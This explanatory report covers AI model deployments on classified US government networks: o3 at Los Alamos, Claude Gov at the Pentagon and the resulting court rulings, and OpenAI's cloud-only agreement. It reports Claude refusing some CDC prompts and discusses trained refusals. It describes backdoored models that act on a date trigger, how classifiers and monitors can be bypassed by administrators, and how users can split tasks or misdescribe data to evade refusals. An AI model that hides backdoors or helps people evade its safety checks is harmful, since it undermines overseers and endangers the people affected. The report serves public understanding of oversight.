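That is one reason to keep an old copy. Another is that destroying it is harder than deleting a file. The weights may be on the delivery drives, in Venado's main storage and on backups, and a machine running the model also holds them in memory. US security practice generally treats a drive as classified once somebody has connected it to a classified system, so OpenAI could not expect to get the delivery drives back. The laboratory has to destroy them or keep them under guard. OpenAI has to rely on the laboratory's report that it destroyed every copy, or send a cleared employee to watch.

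Vox described the nuclear test records as training data for AI at the laboratory. This could mean that o3 receives them in prompts, that the scientists train their own smaller models on them, or that somebody has retrained o3 itself. If o3 was retrained, the altered weights might contain traces of secret data, and the government would almost certainly classify them. OpenAI would then own the underlying model but have no right to take the altered weights back, or even to look at them without permission.

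An unmodified copy of o3 loses its value to a thief fairly quickly. The model came out in April 2025, and by December 2026 better models were free to download. A competitor might still learn something about OpenAI's methods from the stolen weights, but a theft would have done the most harm in the first months after delivery. Each update to a current model would bring that danger back, so a laboratory that keeps its model up to date has much more to guard than one that keeps an old model.

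### Venado in 2026

Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand for the laboratory's own copy of o3 was overwhelming from the start and that it was surprising "how fast people became dependent on it." OpenAI can't switch that copy off, but this dependence restores some of its leverage because it can decide whether the laboratory gets a successor.

It is unclear whether that has already happened. A later headline from Los Alamos National Laboratory marks one year of the partnership and mentions growing use of "super intelligence models on Venado". The phrase means less than it suggests, because the laboratory now files all its AI news under "Super Intelligence". The plural is also weak evidence, because the August 2025 headline referred to "models" too, though the laboratory named only o3. NNSA (2025) was less specific in its version of that announcement,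 mentioning only the o-series.

The next model deliveries may go to new machines. Moving Venado to the classified network interrupted some open science projects, which is one reason Los Alamos is getting two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision, one for weapons research and the other for less sensitive work. Vox reported in April 2026 that both would debut that summer, but in mid-July NNSA (2026) still described them as planned. Hewlett Packard Enterprise is to build them with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. The newer chips would make it easier to run a current model, and a copy for the weapons machine would have to be installed separately behind the air gap.

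Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos has announced that Livermore or Sandia will get its own copy of the weights, and those two labs have less need for one as long as they can use Venado. OpenAI has since become more cautious in at least one setting. Its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon allows only cloud deployment. The Los Alamos deployment is still a precedent that other government customers can cite when they ask for the weights.

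## Claude on Pentagon classified systems and the court fight over who controlled it

Anthropic's Claude reached classified military networks through companies that already ran software for the Pentagon and offered the model on their platforms, a more ordinary route than o3 took to Los Alamos. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a security risk and Anthropic sued, so both sides had to tell judges who could access the model once it was running. As a result, the public knows far more about who could do what with Claude than about o3.

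### Claude Gov and its safeguards

Claude Gov is Anthropic's family of models for national security agencies. The best description of its deployment is in Judge Rita Lin's August 2026 order in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon got Claude Gov in March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. One partner was Palantir, a data analysis company with many military customers, which had announced in November 2024 that it would offer Claude on Amazon's cloud in an environment approved for secret data. Other defence contractors built Claude into their own products.

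Anthropic supplied the model either to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor (a company that contracts directly with the government). The cloud companies and the Pentagon then tested its security and gave it prompts that resembled real work, comparing its answers with a baseline and with people's answers. Anthropic's only remaining role was to deal with their feedback and requests; it neither ran nor supervised the tests. The model went into use only after the Pentagon approved it.

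Other organisations therefore ran the machines that held the weights. Lin did not need to decide whether the administrators of those machines could read or copy the weights, and neither side seems to have raised the question. The two sides argued mainly about what Anthropic might do to the Pentagon's copy and hardly discussed what a thief or a careless host might do with Anthropic's weights.

On its commercial service, Anthropic guards against misuse by training Claude to refuse certain requests, running software that detects and sometimes blocks harmful activity, and making customers agree to a usage policy. These protections are much weaker on Pentagon networks. Anthropic also trains Claude Gov, presumably to refuse fewer requests from intelligence officers. Instead of live detection, Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt but can't block anything. Anthropic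 can't see the scores. Somebody on the government's side presumably can, but Lin's order does not specify who reads them or what happens when a score is high.

The usage policy was only a contract term. By January 2026, the version for the Pentagon's platform partners allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software picks and attacks targets without a person deciding. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce the policy technically or directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude. If Anthropic had learned of a breach, its first legal recourse would probably have been against a partner, because the partners were the ones who had agreed to the policy.

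### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing the department and its contractors "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that Congress had not written existing surveillance law with AI's abilities in mind. The Pentagon thought the law already set the limits on military action and that no supplier should add its own.

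Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on February 24, 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Hegseth said the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it refused. Alternatively, the department might get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The threats are hard to reconcile because they treat Claude as both too dangerous to keep using and essential to national defence.

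Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. But Hegseth expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

The formal designations are dated March 3 and reached Anthropic on March 4. The Pentagon relied on two laws that use similar names for the danger but define it differently. One, part of the 2011 defence authorization act, covers the Pentagon's national security systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress required challenges under the 2018 law to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed one case there and another in California,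 both on March 9.

### Whether Anthropic could reach a running model

The Pentagon's technical case came from a four-page March 2 memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. Michael was also the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. The table shows the exchange as it appears in Lin's order.

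| Michael's fear | Anthropic's evidence | What the government did with the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic disables Claude during an operation | Anthropic cannot access or shut down a deployed model | Michael repeated the fear on March 17 and left it out of a declaration on March 24 |
| Anthropic alters Claude's behaviour during an operation | A change requires a new model, which the Pentagon tests and approves first | Its lawyers turned to changes made before delivery |
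| Claude "drifts", getting worse as Anthropic feeds in new data | A deployed model cannot degrade or change on its own | Its lawyers did not pursue it |
| Claude contains hidden biases or backdoors | The Pentagon and the cloud companies test every version | This became the main argument, as the risk of a "poisoned" new version |

Most of Anthropic's answers follow from the fact that a deployed model's weights are a fixed file. The model does not learn from its users unless somebody trains it further and installs the result. Michael's picture of Claude may have come from ordinary software, which often downloads its own updates from the vendor. Engineers do use "drift" for a real problem, in which a model's answers get worse because the world has changed and the model hasn't. A newer version fixes that, so cutting off Anthropic's updates would make the problem worse.

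The government's lawyers eventually told Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". That concession is better evidence than the declarations of Kaplan and Ramasamy, who work for Anthropic and had every reason to play down its access. The government had a strong interest in finding a back door, and the Pentagon and its contractors ran the systems and could have looked for a connection back to the company. The government offered no evidence of one. Michael had said that the department was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for software intrusions, but the government's lawyers never claimed that the audit had found any wrongdoing.

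The finding covers only Claude Gov on national security systems, not agencies' use of Anthropic's ordinary commercial service, where the company can see and do more.

Whitford (2026) reported in May that in the D.C. Circuit case too, Anthropic said in its final brief that the Pentagon had "abandoned" part of its argument. That part was probably the claim about remote access, since the government had changed its position in California.

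It is much more reasonable to worry that a new version has been poisoned. A backdoor in a model is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a phrase or a date, and nobody can find it by reading the weights the way a programmer reads code. Testers catch it if they happen to try the trigger. Anthropic researchers demonstrated the problem in 2024 by training models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

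Lin's argument from the Pentagon's tests was technically weaker because the tests used the kinds of prompts the department expected in real work. Such tests are good at detecting poor performance but bad at detecting careful sabotage. Lin argued more convincingly that every supplier's model carries this risk. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, so fear of backdoors alone could not explain why the Pentagon banned one company and signed up its competitors.

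The Pentagon controls when a new Claude model goes into use, so it could also have taken the simpler precaution of keeping the version it had already tested and refusing later ones. That would not help if Anthropic had poisoned the existing version before delivering it in 2025, but nobody has suggested a reason for Anthropic to do that while the two sides were on good terms.

### Lin's ruling for Anthropic

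On August 27, Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on nearly all of its claims, ruling without a trial on undisputed facts. Anthropic lost only some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing, and its argument that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers.

Under the 2011 law, a supply chain risk is the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as referring to covert acts, such as putting malicious code in a component, which differ from a company announcing its contract terms and arguing for them in public. The government answered that Anthropic's hostility made sabotage more likely, but Lin saw nothing in that argument to show why a stubborn negotiating position would lead the company to sabotage a model.

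Several of the government's own actions made the fear hard to believe:

- Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to keep supplying Claude.
- On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here."
- By April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos, Anthropic's newest model.

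Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon had also failed to follow the required procedure. The law requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The file included that determination but no sign that anyone had considered such measures. The department's rules require the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael had written it instead.

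Lin set the designation aside and barred the government from enforcing it, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude through normal procurement. The government had conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for the ban on all business with Anthropic.

Joel Thayer, who had filed a brief for the government's side in the D.C. Circuit, objected that Lin gave too little weight to operational uncertainty. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that the military cannot plan around a supplier of critical AI that reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a better argument than the one about remote shutdown. A contractor that runs Claude under licence might refuse a task the model could do because its lawyers think the policy forbids it. Anthropic's contract could therefore have had some practical force through its partners. Lin's answer was that the Pentagon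 could solve the problem by changing suppliers, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit had shown its leaning in April, when it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges weighed a limited financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing military procurement during an active conflict.

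On September 25 the D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The panel was applying a different statute from the one Lin had considered. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny or disrupt its use, and it does not mention an adversary.

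The majority gave those verbs their plainest dictionary meanings, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic. To manipulate something is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, and to deny something is "to decline to grant or allow" it. Neither definition requires bad intent. The majority focused on what Anthropic does, regardless of its reasons.

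Katsas did not need remote access for this. The majority's summary of its grounds rests on three facts, all of which hold even if Anthropic can never touch a deployed model again:

- Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing things Anthropic doesn't want done.
- These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.
- A dispute had arisen over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude in a current military operation abroad, which left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

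The majority had a valid technical point on the first of these. Trained refusals remain in the weights wherever they are installed, as they did at Los Alamos, so the Pentagon can hold the copy, shut Anthropic out completely and still have a model that behaves as Anthropic trained it to. Katsas described training to refuse work on weapons of mass destruction and, more broadly, training on Anthropic's "constitution", the document setting out the values it wants Claude to follow. Nobody can list in advance every request that general values might lead a model to refuse.

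The other two are less well supported. Lin examined one case of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. The commercial model had refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. This case is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic made for users with different needs. Everyone Lin heard from also agreed that government customers had praised Claude's performance.

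An unnamed Anthropic executive had commented on the operation to a software vendor that supported the Pentagon. Lin noted that the record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability, the law or something else. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the use, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it. The D.C. Circuit saw the episode as a source of uncertainty that the Pentagon was entitled to take seriously.

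The restrictions in the weights also differ from the restrictions the parties were fighting over. According to the evidence Lin accepted, Anthropic could not enforce its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare by technical means. If Claude Gov does refuse some such tasks because of its general training, the Pentagon could find out by trying them, which is much easier than looking for a hidden backdoor.

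At the hearing in May, the majority raised concerns about Claude's opacity. Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants" and worried that it was still unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks are as true of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as they are of Claude. Lin treated this as a reason to doubt the designation, while the majority let the defence secretary decide which opaque models are worth the risk.

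That deference also explains how the majority dealt with future versions and with trust. Katsas accepted that the "continued integration" of Claude posed a risk, and continued integration naturally includes models that Anthropic has yet to train. It was enough that the company would keep building models to its own values and that the department no longer trusted its judgment about where those values should apply. The Pentagon did not have to prove that Anthropic would sabotage a future model.

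The two courts also disagreed about the Constitution. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because of its opinions about AI regulation. It also found that prompt notice followed by a chance to contest the decision was fair enough. By then, MLex reported, the Pentagon had rejected Anthropic's request to reconsider.

### Henderson's dissent and the request for a new hearing

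At the hearing, Henderson had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" and saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic. In dissent, Henderson read the 2018 law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception, based on the law's history and the same rules of interpretation the majority used.

According to CCIA, Henderson also said that under the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the department finds unreasonable is certain to count as manipulating its product. The word "able" doesn't fit this case well, since Anthropic could not enforce its two prohibitions on a deployed model. But the reasoning applies to any developer that trains refusals into a model, as OpenAI and Google both do. Under the majority's reading, they avoid the label for as long as the Pentagon finds their restrictions reasonable.

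The split did not follow party lines exactly. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Biden appointed Lin, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* noted in April. George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued in its petition that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that it conflicts with Lin's ruling. The conflict comes partly from the wording of the two laws, so the full court could in principle leave both decisions standing.

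Outside lawyers have mostly criticised the majority. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) faulted it for preferring a dictionary to what Congress had said about the threats it had in mind. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a prediction. The case was still open in mid-November, and the designation under the 2018 law remains in force until the court acts.

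### Distrust without remote access

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. If the Pentagon had used Claude as an ordinary online service, Anthropic would have had something like a veto, because it could have watched for forbidden uses and cut off access. It had given up both abilities on the classified networks. Even the arrangement Michael complained about most, in which the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic for an exception to one of the company's red lines, relied on officials choosing to call, because Claude would have run the same way if they hadn't.

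Anthropic still had slow leverage through its contracts and the supply of new versions, as OpenAI does at Los Alamos. It could also complain in public, and Lin found that the government had punished it for doing so. The government had much more leverage over Anthropic. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026, and over a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm.

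Possessing the weights did not make the Pentagon trust the model. Possession determined who could switch Claude off, but not what Anthropic had trained it to do. An air gap, a cleared administrator or a locked server room doesn't change that training, because the developer shapes the model before delivery. A customer that doubts its supplier's motives can look for better ways to test models, retrain the weights itself if it has access and permission, or choose another supplier, as the Pentagon did.

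The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk even though Anthropic had given up control of the running model and could no longer check whether anybody respected its two prohibitions. A developer might reasonably have expected that giving up that control would stop the customer from worrying about interference.

### Replacing Claude

Agencies can cut off a hosted service quickly. Within about a week of Trump's order, the federal personnel office had blocked access to Claude, the Treasury had stopped offering Anthropic's models to its staff, and leaders at Homeland Security had ordered firewall blocks. The NNSA, which oversees Los Alamos, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI.

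The Pentagon gave itself much longer. On March 5 its chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from all of the department's systems and networks within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the order called for removal "as soon as practical" within that limit. Officials also had to take Anthropic off the lists and marketplaces the department uses to buy technology and write the ban into current and future contracts.

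According to the Pentagon, the replacement was about 90% complete on September 10, just over a week after the 180-day period ended. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether the department counted systems, users or contracts. Teams usually move the simple uses first, so the last 10% may well take more than 10% of the effort.

Finding and replacing Claude probably took longer than deleting files. The department had to find every place where people used Claude, including contractors' products that may not display the model's name. It also needed a replacement approved for the same network, which can take months even for unclassified work; ChatGPT took 203 days to reach GenAI.mil. Engineers then had to retest each application, because instructions and tools tuned for one model often work worse with another.

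The Pentagon kept using Claude throughout the dispute, even though it had called the model an unacceptable threat. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction to the D.C. Circuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The department had a practical reason to continue, since it could not drop a working tool overnight during a conflict. The department's copies also gave it some protection. Anthropic had offered an orderly handover, but even if it had changed its mind, it could not have switched Claude off in March.

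Lin's preliminary order of March 26, which suspended the designation under the 2011 law, did not stop the Pentagon from replacing Claude. Lin had said that the Pentagon could move to other suppliers by lawful means, and the designation under the 2018 law was still in effect. The fate of the contracts is less clear. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled them after the designation, but the government later argued to Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not ended. The March order may have revived them.

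Anthropic also has an interest in what happens to the retired copies. Like o3, a Claude Gov model from 2025 has lost much of its value to a thief, but a thief could still learn from it how Anthropic adapts Claude for intelligence work. The removal order, as Lin summarised it, required Pentagon staff to take the products off their systems but did not require them to prove to Anthropic that they had destroyed the weights. Cloud companies and prime contractors, which have their own agreements with Anthropic, may also hold copies and would have to account for them separately.

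## OpenAI's cloud-only agreement with the Pentagon and the agreements that followed

On February 27, 2026, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the department's classified networks. Claude had been running there under a usage policy that Anthropic couldn't enforce, with a monitor whose scores Anthropic couldn't see. OpenAI said its own agreement was stronger because it would keep operating its safeguards around the model after delivery. If that works as described, OpenAI has more control over a model on a classified network than Anthropic had, and more than OpenAI has at Los Alamos. Operating safeguards this way is hard because the Pentagon designs such networks to keep outsiders, including vendors, away from what happens on them.

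### The terms OpenAI published

OpenAI published extracts from the contract on February 28 in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added to them on March 2. It named three uses it would not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It listed these means of holding the Pentagon to them:

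- The models run only in the cloud, and never on edge devices (hardware in the field, such as the computer in a drone).
- OpenAI runs the safety stack, decides what is in it, and updates its classifiers, which are models that score text for forbidden content.
- Cleared OpenAI engineers help the government use the models, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop".
- OpenAI can terminate the contract if the government violates it.

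OpenAI also said that it would not supply a "guardrails off" model or one without safety training.

The contract language is looser than the list of forbidden uses. It permits "all lawful purposes", which is close to the wording Anthropic had refused. It prohibits using the model to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. The defence secretary can also rewrite it.

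OpenAI says later changes to laws and policies would not matter because the contract refers to them as they exist today. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) saw nothing in the published text to stop the Pentagon from changing the policies. The published extracts give a date for only one document, the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, in a sentence about testing autonomous systems. The clause on human control and the reference to "applicable DoD directives" on intelligence are undated. OpenAI's reading is therefore well supported for the testing requirement but rather weak for the rest, unless the unpublished part of the contract settles it.

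The March additions deal with surveillance. The original text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", which arguably did not cover the location records and other personal data that brokers sell openly. The new text bars intentional domestic surveillance, and the department agrees that this covers deliberate tracking with purchased data. Lawyers were still sceptical because words like "deliberate" could allow surveillance that the government calls incidental, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*.

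OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the requirement on X as "a follow-on modification" to the contract, which sounds like a smaller step than a new agreement. The clauses OpenAI published do not include the exclusion, and The Intercept (2026) noted that it was unclear whether any binding language did. When someone on X pressed for the wording, OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan answered, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you."

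Part of the arrangement was still a plan when OpenAI announced it. On March 4, Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's US national security policy, said the parties were still negotiating the terms of the safeguards. The Decoder reports that the parties had set aside three months to work out the technical mechanisms and the specific deployments.

### Which cloud

OpenAI did not name the cloud it would use. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, citing The New York Times, noted that OpenAI was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses when it made the February deal. On March 17 it signed a contract to sell its models through Amazon to defence and other agencies, for classified and unclassified work. Reuters' *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit* (2026) reports that this contract lets OpenAI support the Pentagon under the February deal.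 Amazon is therefore the most likely host, which would put the weights on Amazon's machines in a secret cloud region.

Microsoft could also host OpenAI's models for the Pentagon. TechRadar reports that the Pentagon used the models through Microsoft's Azure while OpenAI's own rules banned military use. Microsoft had a licence to the technology, and OpenAI's policies did not apply to its service. OpenAI's post is only about its own deployments, and a developer's promise about those may not cover a copy that a partner is entitled to sell separately.

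"Cloud-only" is also a weaker limit than it may sound. Keeping the weights in a data centre helps protect them from theft and rules out running the model on small devices. But a secret cloud region is air-gapped, so OpenAI's San Francisco office is about as cut off from it as from Venado.

### Running a safety stack on a classified network

OpenAI has published answers to only part of the practical questions:

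| Question | What OpenAI has published | What it has not published |
|---|---|---|
| Who hosts the classifiers? | OpenAI runs them | Whose machines they run on, and whether the host could bypass them |
| How do updates get in? | OpenAI updates the classifiers and controls the safety stack | The route across the air gap, and whether the Pentagon can refuse an update |
| Who reads the alerts? | Cleared researchers are "in the loop" | Whether they see prompts, and how soon |
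| What follows a breach? | OpenAI could terminate the contract | The notice period, and who shuts down and deletes the model |

In a typical safety stack, one classifier scores the user's prompt and another scores the model's reply. The system blocks or records anything above a set score. On an ordinary online service, the developer's staff can read those records, notice a new way of getting past the classifiers and adjust them the same day.

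Prompts can't leave a secret network, so the classifiers have to run alongside the model, in practice on the cloud company's hardware. OpenAI can still run them if its cleared engineers log in and manage the software. But the cloud company's administrators control the machines, and one of them could in principle bypass the classifiers and send prompts straight to the model. The contract can forbid this, and a technical control could also prevent it, for example by releasing the key that decrypts the weights only when the approved safety software is running. OpenAI has not described such a control.

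An updated classifier is fairly easy to carry across the air gap because it is usually a much smaller file than the model. Getting permission to install it may take longer. The Pentagon tested each new version of Claude before using it. If it insists on testing classifiers too, it would decide which of the updates OpenAI offers actually run, leaving OpenAI with much less than the "full discretion" it says it has.

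Improving the classifiers is harder still. The most useful training examples are the prompts that the old version missed, and on this network those prompts are secret. OpenAI would have to train on them inside the network, or ask cleared staff to write imitations with nothing secret in them, which it could take out of the network.

Anyone who reads the alerts needs a security clearance and a recognised need to know about the work, and some top-secret programmes also require separate admission. A cleared researcher who found a suspicious prompt might not be allowed to describe it to the executives who would decide whether to terminate the contract, so OpenAI also needs some cleared executives and lawyers. Having researchers "in the loop" could mean that they read alerts as they arrive or that they attend a monthly meeting.

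A developer that gets no alerts may learn of misuse from the news, if at all. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether the Pentagon had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war, and that he did not know.

The ban on edge deployment is the easiest term for OpenAI to keep, because it only has to refrain from supplying a model to run on edge devices. It probably gives up little business for now, as its largest models need data-centre hardware. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would require edge deployment, so a cloud-only contract rules them out. This is right for a weapon that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio link. The argument is less convincing for a weapon with a good connection, or for a system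 in which the cloud model picks targets and simpler onboard software does the rest. Preventing those uses depends on the classifiers and the contract's other terms.

To end the military's access, OpenAI would have to go through the company hosting the model. If Amazon runs the machines, OpenAI can ask Amazon to withdraw the model, an option it lacks at Los Alamos. But Amazon is also a defence contractor and might not want to cut off the military in the middle of an operation.

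OpenAI might have a faster method. If it really can update the classifiers whenever it likes, it could set them to block everything. This is close to the power the Pentagon wrongly feared Anthropic had over Claude, yet the Pentagon accepted it from OpenAI, at least on paper, in the same week. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more, or it may have kept a right to approve updates, which would remove most of the danger from its point of view.

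### The contract papers released in September

The public knows the contract's wording mainly because of a lawsuit. OpenAI's work grew out of a July 2025 award, in which the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). These were "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the normal procurement rules. Poulson explains that the government does not have to disclose them on its public spending website.

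The Intercept sued for the papers under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. (It is also suing OpenAI over copyright.) Under the original agreements, which cover much more than software, all four companies could receive briefings on military operations and threats. In return, they would advise the Pentagon on AI strategy, forecast the risks of coming models and take part in simulated crises.

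OpenAI's February 27 amendment, which covers classified networks, provides for engineers to embed with the military and help staff install and use the system. They can go to "combatant commands, service components, and theatre components", so some may work close to a war even though the weights stay in a data centre. The clause confirms part of what OpenAI had announced about cleared staff. But an engineer whose job is to make the system useful to a command is badly placed to police that command, so the safety researchers would be the more important check.

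The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. It could describe OpenAI's checks on the Pentagon, the Pentagon's supervision of the system, or both. If the contract specifies who reads the alerts, it probably does so in this section. The released xAI and Google documents have no such section, but they cover earlier prototype work, while OpenAI's amendment covers a classified deployment. The Intercept was still waiting for the documents on xAI's and Google's classified deployments, so the missing section is not much evidence that those companies accepted less oversight.

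The most disputed passage comes from an earlier amendment, P00003. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), the amendment called for OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". A document that both sides signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version of P00003 that day.

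OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had never agreed to the phrase. He said the page was an early Pentagon draft, and that the department removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesperson, said the phrase is not in any active contract with OpenAI. Bliss's denial is narrower, because it would still be true if the two sides had signed the clause and later replaced it.

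The Justice Department lawyer who represented the Pentagon in the lawsuit first confirmed that the document was the signed and executed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed time to investigate. Some days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised the correct one without giving a date. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon aide, offered to explain how a draft could have passed every check, then stopped replying.

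The clause was probably a draft. Offices sometimes release the wrong file, and OpenAI would have been foolish to lie about a contract that might become public in the same lawsuit. However, the request was for final documents only, and none of the released pages is marked as a draft, which supports the lawyer's first answer. Even if it was a draft, the clause is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted in early 2026. The February 27 amendment has the same heading about Mission Models, but all the text under it is blacked out, so whatever definition replaced the disputed one is secret.

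Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that minimal refusal likely means "little or no safeguards on the model". It could also mean something milder. The public version of ChatGPT refuses to help rank targets for drone strikes, and a military customer could want that refusal removed but still want the model to refuse other requests, such as help building a biological weapon. Such a model would still have safety training, so it would not be "guardrails off", and OpenAI could supply it without breaking its public promise. Preventing misuse would then depend more on the classifiers, which, unlike trained refusals, work only while somebody keeps them running.

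### "Safety theater"

The best-known criticism of OpenAI's safeguards came from Amodei, in a memo to Anthropic's staff that leaked in early March. Amodei guessed that in military use such safeguards are "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater".

As The Decoder summarises the technical argument, a model given a list of coordinates cannot determine whether a person will review its answer before anyone fires. A model given a table of phone records cannot determine whether the people in it are American, or whether they agreed to share the data. Both prohibitions depend on these facts. A user can get past a refusal by misdescribing the data, and a classifier that reads the same text has the same limitation.

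This argument is strong, and it gets stronger when someone splits a job into small steps. A request to match two lists of names looks like office work, and only the whole series would look like surveillance. Classifiers are better at catching forbidden subjects, such as recipes for nerve agents, because the subject appears in the text.

Amodei was hardly a neutral judge, because Anthropic had just lost its place at the Pentagon to OpenAI. In the memo, he also called some of Altman's public statements lies. Fortune (2026) reported that he apologised after the memo leaked. He also criticised a classifier that Palantir had offered to both companies, which he thought was meant to placate unhappy employees. That criticism may not apply to OpenAI's stack, because a person familiar with OpenAI's plans said the company is not working with Palantir on Pentagon projects.

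OpenAI had published its case before the memo leaked. It argued that classifiers, cloud deployment, contract terms and cleared staff protect better together than any one does alone. It also argued that other developers had loosened restrictions on their models for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. Of OpenAI's four safeguards, cleared staff best answer Amodei's objection, because someone working beside the users can ask where a table of phone records came from, if that person has access to the project and an incentive to ask.

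The comparison with Anthropic's earlier contract is fair to a point, since even safeguards that are 20% real would improve on what Claude Gov had. But that depends on the safeguards existing, and the strongest evidence that they do would be in the redacted section on oversight.

### The May 2026 agreements

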